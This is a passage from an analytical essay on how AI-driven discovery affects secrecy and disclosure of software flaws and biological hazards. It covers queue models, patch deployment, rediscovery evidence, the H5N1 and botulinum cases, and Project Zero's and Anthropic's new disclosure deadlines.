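An incomplete patch can be worse than a late one. If it leaves a way in, attackers learn from it where to look, nobody is protected, and the maintainers have closed the report and moved on. A rushed patch can therefore reveal a flaw that would have stayed secret long enough to be fixed properly.

### When finding more adds only to the queue

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models what happens when AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Let U be the number of undiscovered flaws in a system, and λ the share of them that searchers would find each week without AI. AI multiplies this rate by k, and a fraction θ of the findings are worth repairing. The team can repair at most μ flaws a week. While there is a queue, its length therefore changes each week by

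θkλU − μ

The queue grows if k is greater than μ/(θλU). Faster searching leads to more repairs only up to that threshold, because above it the team is already working as fast as it can and each extra finding has to wait.

An invented example shows how sharp the change is. A program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and searchers find 0.5% of them, or five, each week. Four of the five are worth repairing, and the team can repair ten a week, so it keeps up. Its programmers also introduce five new flaws a week, so the number of undiscovered flaws stays at 1,000. The threshold for k is 2.5, which is the ten flaws the team can repair each week divided by the four worth repairing.

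If AI makes the search five times faster, 20 flaws worth repairing arrive in the first week, and the queue starts to grow by ten a week. It peaks at about 165 flaws after nine months, when a new report has to wait about 16 weeks. The queue then shrinks because the search has already found most of the old flaws, and it disappears after a little under two years.

With a search 20 times faster, the queue peaks at about 550 flaws, and a new report waits more than a year. The team repairs ten flaws a week in both cases for as long as there is a queue, so after a year and a half the faster search has produced no extra patches. It has only added hundreds of previously unknown flaws to the list of those awaiting repair.

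Such a list has some value, because a team that knows about more flaws can repair the worst first. This works only if someone can tell which flaws are worst, and Faghani assumes that overload makes this judgement less reliable. In the model, the quality of sorting falls to 1/(1 + γ(l − 1)) when the team receives l times as many reports as it can sort, where γ sets how strongly overload reduces quality. If γ is 1 and l is 2, the quality halves. The formula is plausible, but Faghani chose it without measuring any real team.

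The model has a more serious weakness as a guide to secrecy. It counts danger only from flaws that defenders have found but not yet repaired, although flaws they haven't found may be just as exposed. It also assumes that a flaw becomes dangerous a fixed time after defenders discover it, even if nobody outside the company knows about it. That may be reasonable if attackers have similar AI systems or if reports leak, but a private discovery doesn't itself make a flaw easier to attack. The model explains convincingly why queues form, but is much less convincing about how much a longer queue raises the risk.

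The long run is more hopeful than the first two years. Once a fast search has found the old flaws, it can find new ones only as quickly as programmers introduce them. In the example, that means four a week worth repairing, and the team can repair ten. If programmers introduced 20 new flaws a week, the queue would never clear. For software that changes constantly, the outcome depends on whether people and AI together introduce flaws faster than they can repair them.

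Faghani also simulated attacks spreading through a network of 260 connected systems. Doubling the repair capacity worked better than weakening the connections between systems by 60%, and doing both worked best. According to the paper's summary, dividing up a network can work better than faster repair when a few systems connect to many others, but the paper's results for such a network show the reverse. The parameters are invented, so neither result is a good basis for deciding how a real company spends its money.

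### Installing the fix

Secrecy gives little protection once a patch is public, because attackers can study it while users are still installing it.

Some of this stage is already fast. Mosk found that Linux distributions, which package software for users, took a median of one day to ship fixes for flaws in Glasswing products. Users take longer to install them. According to studies that Lbath and colleagues collected, automatic updates that ran without asking the user reached half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. In companies, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' computers. Verizon reports that in 2025 organisations had completely dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

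These delays limit how much faster repair can help. Suppose a flaw takes 110 days to repair, and half of its users install the patch within another 27 days. If AI halves the repair time, half the users are protected after 82 days instead of 137, which is 40% sooner. For a company that needs 180 days after the patch's release to update 90% of its computers, the total falls from 290 days to 235, or 19%. In both cases the flaw has to stay secret for 55 days instead of 110, but after the release the company's slowest computers still go just as long without the patch, exposed to anyone who reads it.

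AI can probably speed up most of the work before release. It can reproduce a flaw, draft a repair, test it and adapt it to older versions of the program. In one project, kernel maintainers merged all of these adaptations that an AI system submitted. AI can also test an update against a company's own software before installation, which removes one reason for waiting. But a hospital or factory still has to decide when to switch off a machine that people are using.

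Hardware takes even longer to fix. Chipmakers couldn't repair the Meltdown flaw in processors they had already sold, so operating systems had to work around it. When a regulator must certify each change to a device, AI may help prepare the evidence, but the maker still has to wait for approval. Many older devices get no updates at all, so a flaw in one of them has to stay secret until the owner replaces the device.

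Defenders can also use the time to reduce the number of flaws they need to repair. Lbath and colleagues found the strongest evidence for programming languages that prevent whole classes of memory error. As Google moved new Android code to such languages, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Developers can also delete code. One company used a language model to help remove a fifth of the code that strangers could reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login. In Faghani's model, flaws prevented or removed in these ways never enter the repair queue.

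If nobody can patch a device, its owner can cut its connections to the rest of the network. The owner doesn't need to know what the flaw is, so this also helps against flaws that only an attacker has found.

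## Does the answer change for biology and other sciences?

Many biological hazards are like a flaw in an old device that gets no updates. Nobody can patch the human body, so whoever finds a hazard may need to keep it secret for years. How long it stays secret depends partly on whether AI systems rediscover scientific findings as readily as they rediscover software flaws. There is much less evidence on this, because science has no maintainers to notice duplicate reports.

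### An unpublished answer in two days

*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) describes a good test of rediscovery. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. They put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system of AI agents that propose and rank hypotheses.

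The pieces of DNA travel in a shell like a virus's, but they need a tail to get into a bacterium. Penadés's team had found that the pieces take tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, which lets them enter different species. The system's top hypothesis was the same. The system produced it in two days, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. The headline's comparison of ten years with two days is a poor one, because the laboratory had to prove its answer by experiment and the system only had to suggest one.

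Much of the answer was also already in print. The system had access to the team's 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses in the same cell. The missing step was that they can also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés has said everything the system needed was public, but scattered. Accounts differ on whether it also had private information. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* lists private documents among the system's sources, but *ay ay ay ai*, a post in a microbiology newsletter, says the information the team supplied was all public.

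The earlier paper makes the result less impressive as science, but it shouldn't reassure anyone with a secret, since a rival can read the same papers. A better reason for caution is that the people who asked the question knew it had an answer, which is like telling a model which file contains the flaw. The system also gave four other hypotheses, and Penadés thought they all made sense. A rival would have had five plausible hypotheses and needed a laboratory to find out which was right.

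### Who found the enzyme system first?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The research question came from within the company. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. Next to one of these genes, an agent noticed a string of short repeats that resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

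Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers Claude's key contribution to be the link between the enzyme, the repeats and another protein. Mestre says his group had made that link more than a year earlier. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he calls the two results "essentially the same finding".

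Mestre's group had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had given it key findings. He is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists cannot see the transcripts. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

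If Anthropic is right, a search of less than a day independently found a result that Copenhagen had held privately for over a year. Mestre suspects a leak instead. Rediscovery seems more likely on the public evidence, partly because Anthropic's chief executive also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Several groups were apparently close to the same discovery. But outsiders can't verify what went into the model's training, and someone who finds a hazard and wants to keep it secret probably shouldn't discuss it with a system that a rival runs.

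The 21 hours don't give a rediscovery rate. Anthropic's scientists told the agents which type of enzyme to look for and haven't published the exact instructions. They also haven't reported repeating the search with fresh agents, which would show whether the find was luck.

### One model solved two problems and its rivals none

Mathematics offers better-controlled evidence, and it suggests that some discoveries are within reach of only one model. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 unsolved problems from Paul Erdős's collection. Each model had one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and two older OpenAI models solved none.

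Astra solving two problems while its rivals solved none would be weak evidence by itself, since two successes shared at random among five equal models would go to the same model one time in five. The repeat attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs combined. If each of those eight attempts had a 50% chance of success, all eight would fail only one time in 256. So for a while Astra could reliably do something that its rivals could not do at that price.

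The need for a formal proof may exaggerate the gap, because a model could find the right argument and then run out of budget while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that when an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

Astra's results were also uneven, as they are when models look for bugs. With larger budgets it solved three more problems, but it solved one in only two of four attempts and the others in only one of three attempts each. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them. When it solved a problem more than once, it often did so in a different way. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six solutions of one problem contain three distinct arguments. A rival can therefore end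 a secret by reaching the same result through a different argument.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came in a single release from OpenAI, so this progress shows how fast one company moved but is little evidence of how soon others would have caught up.

Rivals have caught up quickly once they knew which problem to work on. After OpenAI announced its unit distance result in May, Anthropic employees said that Claude Mythos could solve the problem too, often by another route, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. When OpenAI announced ten more results in August, users got two models that were already on sale to prove one of them, as *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports. Since the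 models were already available, people had probably lacked the right question and a reason to spend money on it. A laboratory that announces a dangerous result gives rivals both, even if it withholds the details.

### Similar ideas from different companies' models

No study seems to have counted how often rival AI systems make the same real scientific discovery, as the bug-finding experiments do for software. The nearest measure compares the hypotheses that models propose. For *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and OpenAI the text of 102 papers, about half in biology and half in materials science. They asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper and had a program score how similar the hypotheses were in meaning.

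For the biology papers, hypotheses from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.76 for repeated answers from one model. Bisht and colleagues estimated that ten hypotheses from a single model contained 2.6 distinct ideas, and that taking one from each of ten models raised this only to 3.1. The four open-weight models were just as similar to the rest, so anyone can get much the same suggestions from a model that no company controls.

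The result probably overstates how often rivals would converge. All the models read the same paper before answering, so they had to write about the same subject. Rivals who choose their own questions would presumably overlap less. Two hypotheses can also be close in meaning but differ in the detail that makes one of them true.

Some laboratory problems leave less room for different answers. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, the chemical engineer Jihan Kim (2026) asked 16 separate sessions of one Claude model to search a database of 12,499 materials for the one that stores methane best. The agents used very different methods and reported screening anywhere from about 100 to 5,000 materials, but 11 of the 16 reported the same leading material. Kim calculates a 98% chance that at least one of any three agents picked at random found it. All the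 agents used the same model and database, so this is evidence about rivals with the same tools and a goal that a computer can score.

Fifteen of the 16 also chose the same wrong material as the best. Its database entry was missing part of its structure, which made it look more porous than it is. Half the agents had to pass enforced checks, but these didn't help because they tested the calculations and the error was in the data. Several AI systems may therefore "rediscover" a biological hazard that doesn't exist, so their agreement isn't enough to show that a hazard is real.

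AI agents can still miss what human researchers have found. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents given only the question behind a published machine-learning study scored under 50 out of 100 for reproducing its findings, and their results varied a lot from run to run. Those agents used models such as GPT-5, so newer models may do better.

AI systems' ideas also combine existing papers more often than people's do, which could help a finder judge the risk. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports that 78% of the ideas from automated researchers combined elements of the papers they had read. In a sample of 20 that people checked by hand, 17 of the AI ideas did this and none of the corresponding human ideas did. The co-scientist's hypothesis also combined published pieces. A finding that someone could assemble from existing papers is therefore probably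 easy for AI systems to rediscover, while one that depends on an unpublished measurement or a rare sample should be harder.

### From an idea to something that works

A person who rediscovers a software flaw can test it within minutes on an ordinary computer, but a rediscovery in biology is only an idea until someone with skill, equipment and materials makes it work. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, recent AI discoveries have come mostly in fields where people can verify results quickly, such as mathematics.

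Bisht and colleagues explain that laboratory work is hard for a system that learns from text because published papers leave out most failures and much of what experienced researchers know, such as which procedures need adjustments that nobody wrote down. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, and independent laboratories had made 736 of them by the time its results appeared. This isn't a success rate, since nobody had tried to make most of the others, but prediction was clearly far ahead of laboratory work. A laboratory that withholds its record of failed attempts may keep a useful lead even after a rival has reached the same idea.

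Laboratory work does not add to the delay gained by secrecy, because the attacker has to do that work whether he reads about the finding or rediscovers it. Suppose defenders need 24 months to prepare, an attacker would rediscover the finding after 12 months, and turning it into something harmful takes nine months of laboratory work. If the finder publishes, the attacker is ready in month 9 and people are exposed for 15 months. If the finder tells only defenders, the attacker is ready in month 21 and people are exposed for three months. Secrecy shortens the exposure by 12 months, the same as the wait for rediscovery.

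The attackers' laboratory work gives defenders nine extra months under either policy. If that work took more than 24 months, defenders would be ready in time even after publication, and secrecy would add nothing on this measure. If AI guidance cut the work from nine months to three, people would be exposed for 21 months with publication and nine with secrecy. Better laboratory help for attackers therefore lengthens exposure under both policies, although it doesn't shorten the time the discovery stays secret.

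The need for laboratory work also reduces m, the share of finders who are dangerous, because many people who might misuse an idea can't carry it out. This is a large advantage over software, where a stranger can download working attack code. The advantage is smaller against a state with good laboratories.

### Secrets with no end date

Defenders against a biological hazard may need a vaccine, a treatment, a test that detects an outbreak early, or a way to stop people getting the materials, rather than a software patch. The quickest vaccine programme so far, against Covid-19, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisations, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Thousands of scientists worked on it openly, whereas a secret programme would have fewer people and no patients to test the vaccine on.

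If no countermeasure is expected, the secret has to last indefinitely. At a constant rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the figure RAND got from software exploits, a secret would have a 56% chance of lasting ten years. If the rate started there and doubled every two years, the chance would be about 0.5%. If only one finder in ten would misuse or publish the discovery, the chance that none had done so in ten years would be 59%, even with the doubling. Nobody has measured these rates for biology, but the example shows how much the number of dangerous finders matters. With no patch to wait for, the original discoverer relies mainly on few people being able and willing to do harm.

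### A fix that was mostly software

Microsoft's Paraphrase project is the biological case most like the discovery of a software flaw. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues began to test whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that this software would miss. The software missed many of them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so they found a hole in the screening but didn't show that anyone could make a working weapon.

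They told the US government, DNA-synthesis companies and the makers of the screening software, and kept the finding from the public while the software makers improved their tools. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, has said the team and its partners worked quietly for ten months, using an approach borrowed from computer security. The updated tools caught on average 97% of the altered versions the team thought most likely to work. A preprint describing the results appeared in December 2024, and *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper in October 2025.

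No independent rediscovery during the quiet period has become public. As with software, that is only weak evidence that attackers didn't find it. The design tools were openly available, and biologists had already warned that AI-designed proteins might get past screening, so the general idea was already known. A capable rival could probably have run the same test within months of thinking of it.

Ten months was enough because defenders only had to update software at a fairly small number of companies. The update protects people less completely than a patch does, since the hazardous proteins can still be made and about 3% of the most likely versions still got through. It also has no effect at companies that don't screen their orders, and screening was voluntary in most countries when the paper came out.

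### A toxin that existing medicine could treat

In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, from bacteria in a sick infant. Botulinum toxin causes paralysis and can kill, and their tests suggested that the available antitoxins would not work against the new type. After consulting several US government agencies, they announced the discovery but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until there was an effective treatment.

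Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Existing antitoxin, including the product doctors already gave to patients, neutralised it completely, so defenders did not need a new drug after all. The team published this in 2015, and the sequence is now public.

Nobody is known to have found the toxin independently in the meantime. The discovery depended on a sample from one patient, so a rival couldn't have found it just by reading papers. In that respect the secret was much safer than a flaw in public code, though the same bacteria might have turned up in another patient.

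Secrecy was reasonable given what Barash and Arnon believed, but it also made their belief harder to check, because outside specialists had no sequence to compare with the known toxins. The test that ended the need for secrecy required access to what they had withheld. Anyone who makes such a finding should have a second well-equipped laboratory test it under embargo as early as possible. Early testing will matter more if discovery systems produce many alarming results and some are as mistaken as the one Kim's agents agreed on.

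### Two teams and a flu virus

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began when two teams made similar discoveries at about the same time. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the virus, in different ways, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The teams weren't fully independent, since the same American agency funded both and flu researchers had long discussed the question. Still, if one team had kept its result secret, the other would have had a comparable one within months.

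Both teams submitted papers to journals. The US government asked a biosecurity advisory board to review the papers, and in December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. By then Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta, so only the data could still be kept secret.

The board wanted the details to go to people who needed them, but there was no system for deciding who those people were. Software makers can usually share details of a flaw with one group of maintainers, but the defenders here were flu laboratories in many countries, including those that monitored the virus in poultry and wanted to know which changes to look for. If 200 laboratories received the details and each independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. In February 2012, a World Health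 Organization meeting concluded that partial publication wasn't practical and favoured publishing in full after a delay.

In March the board looked at revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The papers were published in May and June. The delay gave governments time to discuss laboratory safety, and the United States issued a new policy for overseeing such research. Flu scientists also paused this kind of experiment for a year. But nobody used those months to prepare a vaccine or treatment against the altered viruses, so people were hardly better protected when the papers came out. No known outbreak has come from the published work. This doesn't settle whether publishing was wise, because an attacker would still have needed a good laboratory, and few people with one want to start a pandemic.

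### Giving data only to vetted users

The H5N1 board had no system for managing access to sensitive research in 2012, but one existed for the Paraphrase data in 2025. Microsoft's team gave its sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organisation in Geneva, and paid it to manage access over the long term. Researchers who request the material have to say who they are and how they will use it. Experts review the requests, and approved users sign an agreement, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication, which gives authors an alternative to publishing everything or nothing.

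Managed access lets other scientists check a result and improve defences without giving every reader the details, but it depends on judging applicants well. For the same reason as in the flu case, it works best when a modest number of specialists need the data, as with DNA screening, and less well when hundreds of laboratories do.

Withholding data also can't make public data secret again. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, built its open-weight genetic model Evo 2, it left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. This makes the model harder to misuse without further work. But those genomes are mostly in public databases, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to train the model on them. Withholding should work better for laboratory measurements that no outsider has seen, because a rival would have to repeat the experiments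 to get them.

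## When does secrecy help defenders, and when does it only handicap them?

Microsoft's Paraphrase team kept a flaw in DNA screening secret for ten months, and by the end the screening companies had better software. The details of the altered flu viruses also stayed private for months, but nobody used that time to make a vaccine. Only Microsoft's secrecy left people better protected, because the people it told could act on the problem and did.

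Secrecy works best when only a few people are needed to make the fix, all of them know about the hazard, and they can finish before a dangerous finder is likely to turn up. Finishing in time is much easier if the hazard isn't easy for rivals to find. With the more serious OpenSSL flaw, the people needed for the fix knew from the first day, but the flaw was easy to find. Four parties reported it within 30 days and the repair took 84 days, so users were relying on every finder being honest.

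They were also relying on everyone who knew to stay quiet. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, written after the PHP leak, argues that embargoes still work if the participants show restraint. It blames firms and researchers who raced to publish first, and points out that the rules for sharing such information aren't legally binding. Security companies like Akamai benefit from early notice, but the complaint is fair.

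Restraint is hard to plan on, though. A month after the PHP leak, the security firm Calif had a second embargo fail. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), details of Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, leaked by 17 November, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes that afternoon. The fixes must have been nearly ready. When Dirty Frag leaked, by contrast, no Linux distribution had a patch. It therefore helps to finish a repair well before the embargo ends, in case the details leak.

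### When attackers already have the flaw

A finder usually can't tell whether an attacker made the same discovery first, but criminals' adverts give a rough idea of how often defenders are behind. The Russian security company Bi.Zone studied adverts for zero-day exploits posted on criminal sites from January to October 2026 (CNews, *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания*, 2026). It could check 70% of the adverts for a matching public description, and 77% of those still had none by November. So about 54% of all the adverts offered something that, if genuine, the public didn't know about. Nearly half of the unmatched adverts were more than four months old.

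Some sellers are presumably lying, and some makers may have fixed a flaw without describing it. Only a quarter of the adverts claimed the exploit worked on current versions. Bi.Zone also recommends the kind of monitoring that security companies sell. The 54% is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

If a researcher found one of these flaws and told nobody, the buyers could keep using it, but publishing everything would give it to attackers who hadn't bought it. The fact that some attackers already have the flaw is therefore a strong reason to set a short deadline and warn users early, but a weaker reason to publish the details. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic allows seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, and Project Zero, Google's team that searches for flaws, has had the same limit.

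### Defenders outside the circle

Secrecy helps defenders while a fix is being written, but the fix has to be publicized once thousands of people need to act. A handful of people could write the Java fix in private. Every owner of an affected server then had to install it, replacing Java everywhere it was running, including in copies packaged inside other programs. Hackaday notes that scanners that look for vulnerable libraries won't find the flaw. Administrators who couldn't update could switch off the faulty component, but only if someone told them about it.

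Anthropic changed its rules for Glasswing partners over a similar problem. At first, partners had to keep what they found with Mythos Preview inside the programme. In May 2026, Anthropic let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public at their own discretion, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this because most of them were outside the programme.

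Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* accepts that it makes sense to give the largest vendors access first, since models are best at searching widely used software. But it warns that an attacker who knows industrial control systems, medical devices or regional banking software could use such a model on products that Anthropic's engineers don't understand well enough to check. The makers of those products gain little from a secret shared only among the largest companies.

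### Publication as a threat

Reporting a flaw privately doesn't help much if the maker is in no hurry to fix it, which is why Project Zero popularized the 90-day deadline. By July 2019, it had published 1,585 flaws after a fix and 66 without one (Mayersen, *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*). In 2021, only one flaw missed its deadline, although 14% needed an extra grace period (Schoen, 2022).

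These numbers show that makers can meet a deadline, but not how slow they would be without one. The better evidence is that makers given 120 days by the Zero Day Initiative take a median of just under 120.

Project Zero argued in 2019 that attackers find the same flaws often enough to justify pressuring vendors with disclosure deadlines. The evidence Mayersen quotes for this comes from the first edition of Herr and colleagues' study and uses numbers that Herr and colleagues had corrected two years earlier. Project Zero also said that publishing a few unfixed flaws made little difference to attackers, partly because turning a report into a practical attack took a lot of work. That argument is weaker now that there are many more flaws and AI can do much of the work.

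Publishing with no warning puts even more pressure on the maker. In May 2026 a researcher called Nightmare Eclipse, who had a grievance against Microsoft, released demonstration attacks for six zero-days in its products. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* quotes Microsoft as saying its teams were "working around the clock". The pressure worked, but users were exposed from the first hour. A deadline creates much of the same pressure and gives the maker a chance to fix the flaw before it is made public. Microsoft has credited one of the six flaws to two other researchers, which suggests it wasn't much of a secret anyway.

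### Two new sets of deadlines

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced, three days apart, that they would give software makers less time to fix vulnerabilities before they are made public. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* and Infosecurity Magazine describe the new terms, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the company's earlier rules.

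| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Old deadline | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others |
| Old wait between patch and details | 30 days | 45 days |
| New wait between patch and details | None | 30 days |
| Where other terms apply | Attacks under way, details already public, maker asks for publication, some hardware | Attacks under way, software that is hard to update, changes to technical standards, findings that no person has reviewed |

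Silvanovich (2026) says in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have raised the risk that several parties, including malicious ones, find the same flaw. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve and no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Both statements agree with the duplicate reports and the benchmarks, but neither company seems to have published a rediscovery rate.

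Rediscovery isn't the only reason. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one. The team often had to argue with makers over whether a flaw counted as fixed, which a set publication date avoids. Project Zero had also wanted shorter deadlines before AI was the issue. The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period* (2021) reports that the team called its 90-day deadline a starting point that it hoped to lower gradually.

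The first stage of Project Zero's new policy gives makers that release a patch in under 60 days more secrecy than before, and only slower makers get less. Under the old rule, if a maker released a patch on day 20, Project Zero published the details on day 50. Now it waits until day 90 unless the maker asks for earlier publication. Once the 30-day deadline applies, almost every maker will get less secrecy than under the old rule.

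Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about the value of withholding a flaw's details after it is patched. Project Zero introduced its 30-day wait because makers worried that users would still be installing the fix when the details came out. Silvanovich now says the wait creates a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic still waits, but for less time than before. Project Zero is probably right about skilled attackers. But many of the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" can use a clear explanation and would struggle with a raw patch, so another 30 days still gives some protection against them.

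OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion from similar premises. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) left disclosure deadlines open-ended by default, because the company expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that could take longer to repair. OpenAI kept the right to publish when, for example, that was in the public interest. It is unclear whether OpenAI still follows this policy. The policy makes sense if only OpenAI's models are finding these flaws, but much less if other people's models are finding them too.

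### Can makers finish in 30 days?

Makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would hand unfixed flaws to attackers. Project Zero's own records suggest how many. Project Zero (2026) lists its reports from January to 3 November with the dates of the fixes. If we count only reports old enough to have reached each deadline, the record looks like this:

| Deadline | Reports old enough to count | Fixed in time |
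|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 46 | 37 (80%) |
| 60 days | 74 | 32 (43%) |
| 30 days | 84 | 18 (21%) |

These makers had 90 days, so many of them had no reason to finish in 30. Apple also received its reports in large batches and may have fixed the flaws in each batch together. Still, most makers will have to change how they work. Google is one of them, because five of the six overdue reports concerned its own Android software or Pixel phones.

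How many makers have to speed up before a shorter deadline does more good than harm? Suppose they would all take 90 days if left alone. With a 30-day deadline, some finish by day 30, but the others still take 90, and anyone can read about their flaws for the last 60 days. The earlier exposure calculation then gives the share that must finish by day 30 for users to be better off overall:

| Average wait for a dangerous finder | Share that must finish by day 30 |
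|---|---|
| 1 year | 85% |
| 90 days | 52% |
| 30 days | 16% |

The makers' objection is therefore strong only if dangerous finders are rare. It also depends on how the late makers react. If publication scares them into finishing by day 45, the 85% drops to about 40%. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, an older study that followed repairs at hundreds of organisations, is a reason to take the risk seriously. It found that defenders seemed to lose ground when exploit code came out before the patch and gain ground when it came out afterwards.

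Project Zero responded to the makers by phasing in the change, which gives them almost 14 months to prepare for the 30-day deadline. Help Net Security reports that the team still sees some short-term value in delay. The phased change seems a reasonable compromise, especially if dangerous rediscovery is more common by 2028.

Anthropic is giving only about six weeks' notice. As of May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, according to The Decoder. Those fixes took two weeks on average, but the average leaves out the unpatched flaws, so it doesn't show that 30 days is enough. IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快* reports that Anthropic also plans to publish serious flaws that are already past the old deadline, after giving maintainers another 30 days.

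Anthropic's exemptions soften this considerably. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed. Of the 5,087 reports on its dashboard, 3,225 went out without an outside review, and many of those would presumably be exempt. Anthropic says it will also send a patch or workaround with a report where possible.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, worries more about the people who fix the flaws. He warned that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up", ITPro reports. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every flaw Project Zero sent them in 2026, except for one that took 31.

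Project Zero's list supports her, but it contains only about ten such reports. Half are for the Linux kernel, and companies pay many of the kernel's developers. The list shows that volunteers can deal quickly with a few excellent reports. Hutchins worries about what happens when everybody sends reports, and Josh Bressers of VulnCheck agrees that security teams already get more than they can handle.

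Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys defends the change. He says attackers never agreed to the extra thirty days, and that the alternative was to let them set the deadline. This is a good reply when attackers have probably found the flaw already, but if they haven't, publishing before the fix reveals it to them.

The makers also objected that they might put Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe flaws that came without a deadline, and that a maker that can't meet the deadline might stop trying. The phased schedule helps with the second problem but does little for the first.

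### Should severe flaws get less time?

Project Zero argues that a flaw's severity shouldn't set its disclosure date, because severity affects how much the flaw harms users, not how likely attackers are to find it (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). Anthropic does take severity into account, giving makers 15 fewer days for serious flaws.

The exposure calculation mostly supports Project Zero. A severe flaw makes each day of exposure worse, whether the exposure comes from rediscovery or publication, so severity doesn't change which policy is better for users. If a 30-day deadline harms users when a flaw is mild because the maker isn't ready, it harms them more when the flaw is severe.

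But Anthropic's rule can help maintainers with limited time repair the worst flaws first, which a single deadline for everything doesn't encourage. The makers who complained to Project Zero about priorities made the same point. A later date for mild flaws frees time for severe ones, as long as the maintainer can finish the severe ones by day 30.

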